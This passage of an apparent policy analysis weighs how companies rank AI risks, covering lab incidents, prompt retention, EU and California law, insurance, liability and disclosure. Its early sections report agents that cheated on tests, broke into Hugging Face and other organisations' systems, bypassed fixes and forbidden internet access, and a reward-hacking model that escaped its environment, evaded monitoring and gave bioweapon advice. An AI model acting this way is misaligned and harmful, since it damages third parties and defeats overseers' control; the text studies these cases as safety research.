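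The agents were apparently trying to get a good score. Of the tasks they discussed with one another, 93% came from a group of 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Most agents had already found the answer by cheating, but some continued the attack for days because they wrongly expected the scoring program to check how they had found it. A few agents refused to take part.

Ordinary safeguards would have helped a lot. In later tests, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it puts around its models in ChatGPT could make them over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. OpenAI had not been running its monitors on the original tests, but it concluded that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face. That conclusion is probably a little optimistic, because OpenAI had improved the monitors with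 hindsight.

But security work had already failed once. In early July the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI's security team blocked a route the agents had used, removed exposed passwords and rebuilt the service. By 8 July the agents had found new routes. In late May a different team had noticed agents messaging each other and accessing the internet when this was forbidden, but the leaders who handled the crash didn't understand how much the agents were communicating. The security team had repaired the flaws it knew about, but the models still tended to look for more.

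OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models had entered real organisations' systems. Anthropic later found a fourth, from January 2026. In the first three, a configuration mistake had left the internet open, so the models didn't need to break out. They had been told they had no internet access, and they mostly treated the real systems as part of the exercise. In the most serious case, Claude got into a company's database and reached several hundred rows of real data.

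Claude used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to reach hadn't noticed. Corporate security teams normally try to fix weak passwords to keep out human thieves, so better data protection might have stopped some of the AI agents too. It would have helped Hugging Face less, because the agents there exploited previously unknown flaws.

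Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed the incidents to failures in operational security and two faults in the models. The models may have explained away evidence that the systems were real, and they were willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. The later view deserves more weight because it followed more investigation and is less convenient for Anthropic.

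Most of this evidence comes from the two developers, although METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research published their own report on OpenAI's incident. The evidence supports the overlap quite strongly for keeping agents within limits. It also suggests that the overlap may shrink as agents improve, since a very good hacker may get past limits that stop a mediocre one.

### What data protection leaves out

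A frontier developer could protect every customer record and still not know whether its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. The table compares the main safeguards.

| Safeguard | Effect on data leaks | Effect on catastrophic risk | Who can do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited access rights for agents | Fewer files can leak | Agents can misuse fewer systems | Deployers and developers |
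| Logging and monitoring | Helps to trace what leaked | Can reveal an agent acting outside its task | Deployers and developers |
| Human approval | Prevents some wrong disclosures | Prevents some harmful actions | Deployers and developers |
| Incident response | Limits the loss | Lets somebody stop an agent quickly | Deployers and developers |
| Zero data retention | Leaves little at the provider to steal | None, and can hide misuse | Developers and cloud companies offer it, deployers choose it |
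| Tests for dangerous capabilities | Very little | Show which precautions a model needs | Developers, government institutes and invited testers |
| Protection of model weights | Often protects customer data as well | Keeps thieves from removing a model's safeguards | Developers and companies that host the model |
| Alignment research | Makes agents less likely to take data for a task | Makes models less likely to act against people's wishes | Mainly developers, with some outside researchers |
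| Not releasing a model | None | Keeps its abilities from the public | Developers, or governments with the power to stop them |

A bank can test whether its AI assistant reveals customers' files, but generally not whether the underlying model could help a terrorist. That would take expertise and access to a version without safeguards, and the bank has neither. Anthropic says its outside testers include the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart and METR. The bank could choose a vendor by its test results, but Stanford HAI found few results to compare. Among seven leading models from around the end of 2025, only Claude Opus 4.5 came with published results on more than two of nine common tests of safety and responsible AI. Developers run internal tests but rarely publish the results in a comparable form.

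Tests for dangerous capabilities can also cause data breaches. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents entered other organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability, for which the developers had removed safeguards. Anthropic now asks outside testers to block internet access by default, check beforehand that each task is solvable, and monitor the tests as they run. A developer that skipped the tests would avoid this risk but know less about the model it was releasing.

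Protecting model weights is the closest of these safeguards to ordinary security. In 2026, Anthropic reduced the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that held model weights or customer data, so the same work protected both. Most deployers never hold the weights of the models they rent. A company that runs a freely downloadable model does hold its weights, but they aren't secret because anyone can download them.

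An experiment by Anthropic shows why security can't replace alignment research. The company deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed exercises where cheating could earn a high score. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment and attacked simulated companies. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring, and it gave advice on making biological weapons in order to get a high score from the program grading its answers. The publicly available Claude models that Anthropic tested didn't misbehave to the same degree.

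The experiment was deliberately extreme, so it shows that rewarding a model for cheating can have these effects, but not how often it does. Flawed exercises are common, though. When Anthropic stopped changing its training exercises for about a month in spring 2026, it found problems in more than 10% of those in use. A deployer can't inspect the exercises, and even the best access controls wouldn't repair a model that had learned from flawed ones.

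Only a developer can pause a model's training. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training for two weeks after its incident, and that Anthropic paused some for several weeks. A developer can also keep a model from the public. Anthropic offers its Mythos models only to approved partners, and sells the same underlying models with extra safeguards under the name Fable. But a model can do harm without being released. OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

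For a typical deployer, then, the order of priorities makes little practical difference, because its own security work is also most of what it can do about catastrophe. A developer has at least four other jobs, and data protection helps little with three of them.

### Why providers want to keep prompts

Under zero data retention, a provider can still check each prompt with a classifier, a program that looks for signs of misuse, before discarding it. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains why Anthropic also wants to retain data from its strongest models. An attacker can send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one will work. If each had a 0.5% chance of getting through, 500 attempts would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The attempts may look alarming only when seen together. Spying and extortion campaigns can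 also consist of many requests that look harmless separately.

OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, and adds the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user has told it to stop. Neither company gives figures for how much more misuse it catches by comparing requests, so outsiders can't tell whether the benefit is large. The reasoning is plausible, though, and banks look for fraud similarly, by comparing transactions.

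Keeping prompts also creates risks. If a provider stores a customer's prompts for 30 days, a thief who breaks into its systems can steal them, and a court can order the provider to hand them over.

### What the current terms allow

When Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, it required business customers to let it keep their prompts and the models' outputs for 30 days. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements for these models, and customers could not opt out. They could keep zero retention only by staying with older models. The rule now also covers later versions, up to Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, although Anthropic's *Covered Models* describes a temporary exemption for some customers.

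Anthropic's employees can't normally read the stored conversations. A small group of reviewers can read one if, for example, an automated system flags it, and Anthropic logs each access. It deletes the data after 30 days unless a conversation has been flagged or the law requires otherwise.

OpenAI still offers zero data retention to customers it approves. Google Cloud's *Google models not designated as "Google Frontier Models" or "Advanced AI"* sets separate terms for ordinary Gemini models, one Gemini model with fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work, and other developers' most capable models.

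| Models | What the provider may keep | How a business can limit this |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Fable and Mythos, version 5 onwards | Prompts and outputs, for at least 30 days | Temporary zero retention on Fable for eligible customers, and later storage in the customer's own cloud |
| OpenAI's models | Prompts and outputs in abuse logs, usually for up to 30 days | Zero retention, if OpenAI approves |
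| Ordinary Gemini models on Google Cloud | Suspicious prompts, for up to 90 days | A negotiated master agreement with Google Cloud |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Cyber Permissive) | Prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days, inside the customer's environment | A master agreement, which rules out human review |
| The strongest Anthropic and OpenAI models on Google Cloud | All prompts and outputs, for up to 30 days | Zero retention, if the model's developer approves |

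OpenAI makes exceptions to zero data retention. It keeps images it suspects show child sexual abuse, because the law requires it to report them. It can also withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model to investigate or prevent a severe risk, if it gives written notice. Its staff may then read the content its classifiers flag.

Some exceptions to zero retention have nothing to do with safety. According to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, customers who connect a model to Google Search must let Google store search queries for up to three days, and those who connect it to Google Maps must let Google store prompts and outputs for 30 days. Google's models also cache data for up to 24 hours unless the customer turns this off. A risk officer who has negotiated zero retention should therefore also check which features staff use.

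### Looking for misuse without reading the chats

*Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an early method Anthropic developed to study usage while protecting privacy. Clio uses a language model to summarise each conversation without personal details, and then groups similar summaries. The model writes a description of each group, and Clio discards groups that are too small and checks the rest for private information. An analyst can then see what people use Claude for without opening their conversations. Anthropic used Clio to find a network of accounts using similar prompts to produce spam, although no single conversation broke the rules.

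Clio needs conversations to analyse, so Anthropic excluded organisations with zero-retention agreements. Discarding small groups of conversations protects individuals but also hides very rare events, such as one person planning a biological attack. To stop that person, somebody would have to trace the pattern back to an account.

In August and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced systems that leave stored conversations with the customer. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing automatically looks for patterns across a customer's interactions and sends OpenAI only the type and severity of any risk it finds. OpenAI also plans a version in which it stores the data but the customer holds the encryption keys. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a similar system, in which warnings go to the customer's staff and no Anthropic employee has to read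 anything.

False alarms are a serious problem for any such system. Suppose a company has 10 million conversations, of which 100 involve dangerous misuse, and the system catches 90% of the misuse but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless conversations. It would produce 90 correct warnings and about 10,000 false ones, so somebody would have to read a lot of innocent conversations to find the dangerous ones. (These numbers are invented, but the problem arises whenever misuse is rare.)

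Anthropic's customers will do this reading themselves. They have good reason to look hard for a stolen password or a rogue employee, which could hurt them. The arrangement would work badly if the customer were the attacker, or if its security team were too busy to look. OpenAI can act on a warning directly, but it may have to decide whether to suspend a customer without seeing what the customer did. The customer can then choose to share the conversation to appeal.

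### How customers react when the terms change

In May 2025, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted, including chats that users had deleted. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI over copyright and wanted the chats as evidence. The order, which OpenAI fought, covered ordinary ChatGPT users and many businesses, but not customers with ChatGPT Enterprise or zero data retention. Ars Technica reported that some users panicked, consultants warned clients to be careful with sensitive data, and some people recommended competitors' products. OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended that September.

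The complaints show that some customers cared, but they don't show how many left. ChatGPT's weekly users rose from about 500 million that spring to 800 million in October, so most users evidently stayed. Businesses that already had zero retention had a new reason to value it.

Large companies reacted more strongly to Anthropic's rule in 2026. According to the blog TokenKarma, The Verge reported that Microsoft had restricted its employees' use of Fable 5 because of the retention requirement, while still letting them use other Claude models. The Stack wrote that the policy had "put off" business customers. OpenAI then announced its own system, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's 30-day rule. Less than two weeks later, Anthropic announced that customers would be able to store the data themselves.

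Anthropic says it designed the new system with more than 100 customers, including every American bank that regulators consider important to the global financial system. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that these large buyers chose to take part and don't represent the whole market. A small firm without its own security team may care less about where its prompts are stored and would have more trouble reviewing warnings.

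Still, these customers got a frontier developer to change a safety policy within three months, so large deployers have some influence when they act together. They used it to get better privacy, but they could also ask for comparable results from tests for dangerous capabilities.

Privacy and misuse detection therefore do conflict, mostly over who stores the prompts and who may read them. Customer-held storage could resolve much of this conflict if the automated checks work well, which outsiders can't yet judge. Under Anthropic's temporary exemption, some businesses can already use Fable 5.2 for internal work with no data retention. Anthropic still checks their requests in real time, but for now it has accepted the monitoring gap that it introduced the 30-day rule to close.

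## Whether law, liability and insurance set the order

A bank that leaks customer data can expect to hear from a regulator, but hardly any regulator will ask what the bank is doing about the risk of human extinction. Companies may therefore rank AI risks mainly by what they can be punished for. If so, their ranking is weak evidence of which dangers are greatest, and a new law could change it.

Survey answers give this idea some support. Stanford HAI reports that 60% of organisations said the GDPR influenced their responsible AI decisions, and 43% said the same of the EU's AI Act. Only 12% chose "none of these/no change", down from 17% a year earlier, and some of them may have been influenced by an unlisted rule, such as a banking or health regulation.

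The answers are only suggestive, because respondents could name several rules and didn't say what any of them had changed. Responsible AI grew out of data protection work, so the GDPR might well lead the list even if nobody feared a fine. Respondents also named rules that carry no penalty at all, such as NIST's risk framework, which got 33%. Another 21% named a US presidential executive order on AI, slightly more than the year before, although Donald Trump had revoked Joe Biden's order in January 2025. (Some may have meant a later order.)

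Comparing the penalties with companies' ranking of the risks is a better test. Privacy law has produced very large fines, yet in the same survey privacy came fourth, 20 points behind inaccuracy, which no comparable law punishes. European regulators imposed about as much in fines in 2025 as in 2024, while the share of organisations that called privacy relevant fell from 60% to 54%. So fear of punishment doesn't explain the top of the list well. It explains the bottom better, since a typical deployer faces no penalty for ignoring catastrophic risk. But a typical deployer can also do almost nothing about that risk, and that alone would put it at the bottom.

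### Who can be fined, and for what

The GDPR has two levels of fine. A company that breaks the regulation's basic principles, for example by using personal data without a legal basis, risks up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For many organisational failures, such as not telling the regulator about a breach in time, the limits are €10 million or 2%. DLA Piper's *GDPR fines and data breach survey* (2026) notes that people may also claim compensation.

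| Rule | Whom it binds | Largest fine | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Developers and deployers that handle personal data | €20 million or 4% of turnover | More than €7.1 billion in fines since May 2018 |
| AI Act, banned practices | Developers and deployers | €35 million or 7% of turnover | Enforceable |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | Developers of the models | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Enforceable since 2 August 2026, information requests sent |
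| AI Act, transparency | Developers and deployers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Applies since 2 August 2026 |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers and deployers | €15 million or 3% of turnover | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |

European regulators issued about €1.2 billion in GDPR fines in 2025, according to DLA Piper's *Personal data breaches in Europe reach 443 per day* (2026). A few very large companies account for much of the total. The biggest fine was €530 million, against TikTok, for sending European users' data to China. RTÉ's *Ireland remains Europe's top data enforcer with €4bn total fines issued* reports that TikTok is appealing, and that Ireland, where many American technology companies have their European headquarters, has imposed €4.04 billion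 in GDPR fines since 2018. British fines over the same period came to £65 million, according to Decision Marketing's *ICO inaction exposed again as EU GDPR fines top €7bn*.

A regional bank or a shop with a chatbot is therefore unlikely to pay anything like these sums. But it must report most personal data breaches to a regulator, normally within 72 hours. European regulators received an average of 443 such notifications a day, 22% more than the year before. To meet the deadline, a company needs people who can detect a breach, work out whose data it involved and write the report. This reporting duty probably influences most deployers more than the risk of an enormous fine does, because it gives data protection a permanent staff and budget.

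The AI Act places its most serious duties on developers. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) says that companies offering the most advanced general-purpose models must address risks of large-scale harm, including biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks and loss of control. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), the Commission's AI Office can demand documents, test a model, order changes and, in serious cases, have it withdrawn from the market. But developers generally have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

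None of this binds a company that only rents a model. The Act does require deployers to label deepfakes and to tell people when a system is being used to recognise their emotions. It also bans some uses, such as certain kinds of manipulation and social scoring, and breaking these bans carries its highest fines.

Deployers' heaviest duties concern "high-risk" systems, which include those that score loan applicants or select job candidates. Deployers will have to monitor these systems, keep their logs and assign trained people to oversee them. These rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but according to the law firm Cooley, a regulation postponing them came into force on 27 July. A bank that uses AI to score borrowers now has until December 2027 to comply. Even then, the rules will mostly protect the bank's customers from unfair or unsafe decisions. The EU has made developers responsible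 for catastrophic risk and deployers largely responsible for the treatment of individuals, which roughly matches what each can do about those risks.

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers only developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, so it doesn't bind ordinary deployers. Its fines apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. They must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell a state agency about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Loss of control over a model generally counts as such an incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, so a serious near miss might not qualify. Saeri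 and colleagues add that the incident reports aren't public.

### When a fine is large enough to matter

In an earlier example, a frontier developer worth $20 billion could spend $10 million a year on a testing programme worth $100 million to society but only $200,000 to its shareholders. Suppose it also has $4 billion in annual sales, so its largest possible fine under the AI Act's rules for models is about $120 million. If skipping the tests carried a chance of more than about 8% each year of incurring that fine, the programme would pay for itself. The fine can be far smaller than the $10 trillion cost of the catastrophe, as long as the fine multiplied by the chance of incurring it exceeds the cost of the precaution.

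SB 53's penalty is too small to do this. Even if the developer were certain to pay $1 million for skipping the tests, its shareholders would still save $8.8 million a year. The law might work in other ways, such as by embarrassing a developer that broke its own published policy or by protecting employees who report dangers.

Whether 8% is realistic in Europe depends on the AI Office, which has said that its first tool will be "technical compliance dialogues", or discussions with developers about how they meet the rules. A developer could reasonably expect several of these discussions before a maximum fine. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

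### The EU's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office began using its powers within weeks. In September 2026, Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026) described the first reported requests for information, sent to developers the Commission didn't name. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over the agents that had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

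Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to the Euronews report recounted in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, said the office's requests covered security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One security question was whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

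Formal investigations could open in December 2026 or January 2027, according to a Bloomberg report described in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The European Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

Some lawyers think the AI Act doesn't cover the break-ins, because they happened during testing and the Act exempts research. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. If the lawyers are right, the EU could fine a developer over a model it sells but not over an unreleased one that attacks somebody during a test. The GDPR has no equivalent exemption, so if a bank copies real customer records into a test system and they leak, it has had a data breach like any other.

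The dispute matters beyond these two companies because a developer may discover a dangerous ability in its own laboratory before releasing a model. A law that applied only after release would not cover some of the most important decisions about catastrophic risk.

### What insurers will pay for

Insurance can influence a company's priorities even when regulators don't. A typical cyber policy pays for investigating a breach, notifying customers, restoring data and replacing income lost while systems are down. It usually also covers lawsuits by people whose data leaked. It may cover regulatory fines where the law allows, though many European countries don't allow it for GDPR fines.

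Insurers also ask for precautions. After ransomware claims rose sharply around 2020, many raised prices and began to insist on backups and multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). A head of security who wants money for backups can therefore tell the finance department that the company may lose its insurance without them, but nobody can make that argument for alignment research.

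These policies apply less clearly to AI. If an intruder steals records through a chatbot, a cyber policy will probably cover the theft as it would any other. If an agent with permission to edit the records deletes the wrong ones, coverage may depend on whether the policy includes system failures as well as unauthorised access.

Some insurers have started to exclude AI from other types of policy. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability insurance. One version excludes bodily injury and property damage as well as harms such as defamation. The insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for policies that protect directors and professional firms, covering almost any use of AI. These exclusions could make companies more careful, since they would bear the losses themselves, but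 only if they know about the exclusions before an accident. Specialist insurers have meanwhile begun to sell cover for AI errors, including a product launched at Lloyd's of London in 2025 for losses from faulty chatbots.

Catastrophic losses are much harder to insure because so many claims could arrive together. Suppose an insurer sells 10,000 policies, each with a 1% yearly chance of a $1 million claim. It can expect about 100 claims a year, or $100 million. If the claims are independent, it will almost never receive more than 140. Now suppose all 10,000 customers use the same AI model, and they all have a claim if it fails, which has a 1% yearly chance. The average cost is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and $10 billion in a bad one. (The numbers are invented.)

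Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon made the same distinction to the Financial Times in November 2025. He said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not a mistake by one AI provider that caused thousands of losses at once. Insurers had similar fears about cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware spread from Ukraine to companies around the world, and the drug maker Merck alone claimed about $1.4 billion. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, lost in a New Jersey appeals court in 2023, and then settled. Lloyd's now requires its insurers to exclude some losses from state-backed cyberattacks.

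Insurers also have no past claims to use in pricing cover for AI catastrophes. Trout estimated that the commercial market could cover $20 billion, which is 0.2% of a $10 trillion catastrophe. Insurance therefore gives companies a fairly strong reason to protect data, a weaker one to control their agents, and almost none to prevent the worst outcomes.

Governments may be able to partly change this, judging by nuclear power. Under a 1957 American law, the Price-Anderson Act, operators must buy private insurance for each site. If the damages from an accident exceed that insurance, all operators contribute to a shared fund, so each has a financial interest in the others' safety. Trout's 2024 paper proposed limited but compulsory liability for frontier AI developers on this model. Public money would still have to cover damages above the limit.

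### Making developers pay for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil has a more ambitious plan. Courts can't collect damages after a catastrophe that bankrupts the developer or kills everybody, so Weil would have them charge for the risk earlier, when a related but smaller accident reaches court. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposes punitive damages, meaning damages on top of compensation, for the uninsurable harm that the developer risked. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, and Weil would drop that condition. In simplified form:

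Extra damages = compensation × (expected uninsurable harm ÷ expected harm that courts can compensate)

Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance each year of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe, and also causes an average of $2 million a year in smaller accidents of the same kind. The expected loss from the catastrophe is $10 million a year, five times the loss from the smaller accidents, so a victim of one of those accidents with $1 million in losses would receive another $5 million in extra damages. The developer would pay an average of $2 million a year in compensation and $10 million in extra damages, which together equal the total harm it should expect to cause each year. It would then have a financial reason to prevent the catastrophe without a regulator telling it how.

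The break-in at Hugging Face resembles the accidents Weil has in mind. It did limited damage, but a developer that can't contain its agents might one day fail to contain something worse.

The main objection is that a court would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe. In the Forecasting Research Institute's project, the concerned group's estimate was more than 160 times the sceptics'. If a court multiplied the one-in-a-million chance in this example by 160, the extra damages would rise from $5 million to $800 million. A judge has no good way to choose between experts who disagree that much. Defenders of the plan can rightly reply that a regulator has to make a similar guess when it decides how strict to be, even if it never writes the number down. But a regulator can revise a rule when the evidence changes, while a developer can't easily recover damages it has already paid.

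American constitutional law is another obstacle to the plan, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of at least ten times the compensation would be lawful. Legislation might get around this, for example by treating the payment as a charge for creating risk. The plan also fails if no suitable accident comes before the catastrophe, though it could still be worth having for the cases where one does. Deployers would notice it mainly through higher prices and stricter contracts.

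### What compulsory reporting changed elsewhere

A government could also require companies to report their AI risks without telling them what to do about them. This approach seems to have worked for greenhouse gases. From autumn 2013, the United Kingdom required listed companies to publish their total emissions in their annual reports. *The impact of carbon disclosure mandates on emissions and financial operating performance* (Downar, Ernstberger and colleagues, 2021) compared these companies with listed companies elsewhere in Europe over ten years, using verified emissions from individual power stations, steel mills and other sites.

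The British companies cut their emissions by about 8% relative to the others, with no significant change in their gross margins. The result is surprising because anyone could already have added up the public figures for each site, and more than two-thirds of the companies also took part in a voluntary reporting scheme. Downar and colleagues suggest that putting one total in the annual report exposed companies to pressure from investors, customers and employees.

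The size of the effect is uncertain. An earlier draft by Downar and colleagues put the reduction at 14% to 18%, depending on the method. Downar and colleagues couldn't rule out that companies moved some emissions outside Europe, and other reporting duties began at the same time. Still, companies apparently reduced their emissions even though most of the harm falls on people outside the company, as it would in an AI catastrophe.

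Cybersecurity is a less encouraging precedent. Studies reviewed by Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that American companies wrote more about cyber risk after the Securities and Exchange Commission issued guidance, but researchers still disagree about whether the disclosures improved. In 2023 the commission adopted stricter rules that require companies to describe how they manage cyber risk.

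The difference may come from what companies had to report. When a company publishes its emissions in tonnes, anyone can see whether they have fallen since last year. A company that only has to describe its cyber risks can satisfy its lawyers by adding a paragraph to its report, without reducing those risks. AI risk is closer to cybersecurity because misalignment has no agreed unit of measurement.

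### A standard report on AI risk

Saeri and colleagues propose a reporting scheme with three tiers. In the first, all large companies would report on a short list of widely shared risks, such as cyberattacks that use AI. The second would cover the risks to which a company's sector is especially vulnerable, and the third would cover those for which its role in AI makes it responsible. A bank that deploys AI would report on cyberattacks, fraud, and multi-agent risks, which arise when AI agents interact. Experts gave deployers a responsibility score of 4.7 out of 5 for multi-agent risks, higher than for any other risk. Yet only about 1% of the deployers among the 100 largest companies acknowledged these risks.

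For a frontier developer, the third tier would presumably include misalignment and dangerous capabilities, so the scheme would put most of the pressure where it could do some good. The second tier is more awkward because the same experts rated finance as extremely vulnerable to both, so a strict version would make every bank report on them. Most banks have nothing useful to say about either and would probably copy a competitor's wording.

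Boilerplate is a danger for the whole scheme. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found plenty of boilerplate in 10-Ks, where a misleading statement can already lead to a lawsuit. When 24 organisations reported voluntarily under the Hiroshima AI Process, an international framework, reviewers found the answers too general and inconsistent to compare. A new version from May 2026 has more structured questions, but a company can still complete it without naming any risk it faces.

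Saeri and colleagues would therefore ask companies to state which measure addresses which risk. ISO/IEC 42001 already requires a list of controls, with a reason for including or leaving out each one, so companies that follow it have already done part of this work. A bank that named "unintended actions by AI agents" as a risk would have to say whether it limits the agents' access, checks their payments or does nothing.

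Including some numbers would make copying harder still. A bank could report how many of its agents can move money, how many of their actions staff had to reverse, and how quickly it can switch them off. Auditors would need to check these figures, because companies would find ways to make them look good, as they do with other figures. For misalignment, a developer could publish how often its models exceeded their limits in a standard test. A bank would learn more from that figure than from a paragraph about "evolving risks", unless the models had detected the test and behaved differently because of it.
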